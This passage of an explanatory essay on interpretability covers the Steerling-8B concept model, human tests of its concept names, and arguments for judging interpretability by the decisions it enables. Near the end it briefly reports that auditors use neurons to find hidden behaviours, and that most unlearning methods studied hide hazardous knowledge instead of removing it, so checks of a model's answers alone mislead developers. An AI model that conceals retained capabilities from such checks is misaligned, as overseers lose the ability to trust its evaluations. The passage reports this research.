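Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues also trained many smaller models, with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The models with the module performed slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted concepts better and relied less on the residual.

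The evidence that people can understand the concepts is more limited. Language models had extracted and named the concepts from millions of documents, so the team tested whether the names made sense to people. Nine people read lists of words typical of 100 concepts and wrote their own names for them. They recognised a concept 55% of the time and judged the list incoherent 17% of the time. Eight people then rated competing names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing who or what had written them. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names by other participants 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less.

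So the names are good, at least for those 34. But the participants compared the names with words from documents, not with what Steerling-8B's variables encode. A variable with a well-chosen name like "sports" could still encode gender. The team uses a language model to judge at scale whether variables match their names, and treats the human study as support for doing so.

Madsen and colleagues' definition is closer to the usefulness definition than to the computational one. It requires that people can find out which words and concepts influenced an output and which training texts resemble it, but not that they can compute the output themselves. They can also act on this information by turning a concept up or down. In Lipton's terms, the definition keeps a version of decomposability for the last step and gives up simulatability.

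It still falls well short of the usefulness definition, because none of the five conditions concerns whether the model is right about the world or whether its users rely on it sensibly. The explanation from a loan model built this way could correctly identify "frequent house moves" as the concept that led to an applicant being refused, but the bank would still have to find out whether people who move often repay less reliably.

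### Judging explanations by the decisions they change

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should judge interpretability work by the decisions it enables outside interpretability research. This standard would apply to both of these projects. An insight counts as actionable if it leads people to do something they would not otherwise have done, such as overriding a prediction, cleaning up training data or refusing to deploy a model.

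They grade work on how precisely it specifies an action (concreteness) and how good the evidence is that the action helps (validation). Concreteness alone would be a poor guide. For example, deleting age from the disease score is a very concrete action, but it makes the score much worse.

The standard also requires researchers to specify who is supposed to act. A developer may want to know which training examples cause an error, while a clinician needs reasons in medical terms. The researchers could act on the apartment formula, but the participants were much less able to.

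Orgad and colleagues want interpretability methods compared with ordinary alternatives as well as with each other. They cite a benchmark in which plain instructions and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. Steerling-8B's concept controls should therefore be compared with telling the model to avoid a topic. For tools that advise people, they recommend studying whether the users' own work improves. Singh and colleagues ran such a study with agents as the users, and someone could repeat it with human analysts.

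Large AI companies have moved in the same direction. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of how neural networks work, but now concentrates more on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A team at Google DeepMind made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

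There is still a case for seeking complete explanations, because nobody can predict which basic research will be useful. Orgad and colleagues credit this argument to David Bau and don't dispute it. Complete explanations may also be more achievable than they seemed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that single neurons in language models are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, and that they help auditors find hidden behaviours. They also found that most of the methods they studied for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a developer who looked only at the model's answers could easily have concluded that it was gone.

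A partial explanation also can't show that something is absent. A bank may need to know that gender plays no part in its decisions. With a linear model, it can read the list of features and check whether any of them is a proxy for gender. With a model like Steerling-8B, it can switch off every concept that mentions gender, but information about gender may remain in the residual, in the unnamed concepts or in a concept labeled "sports".
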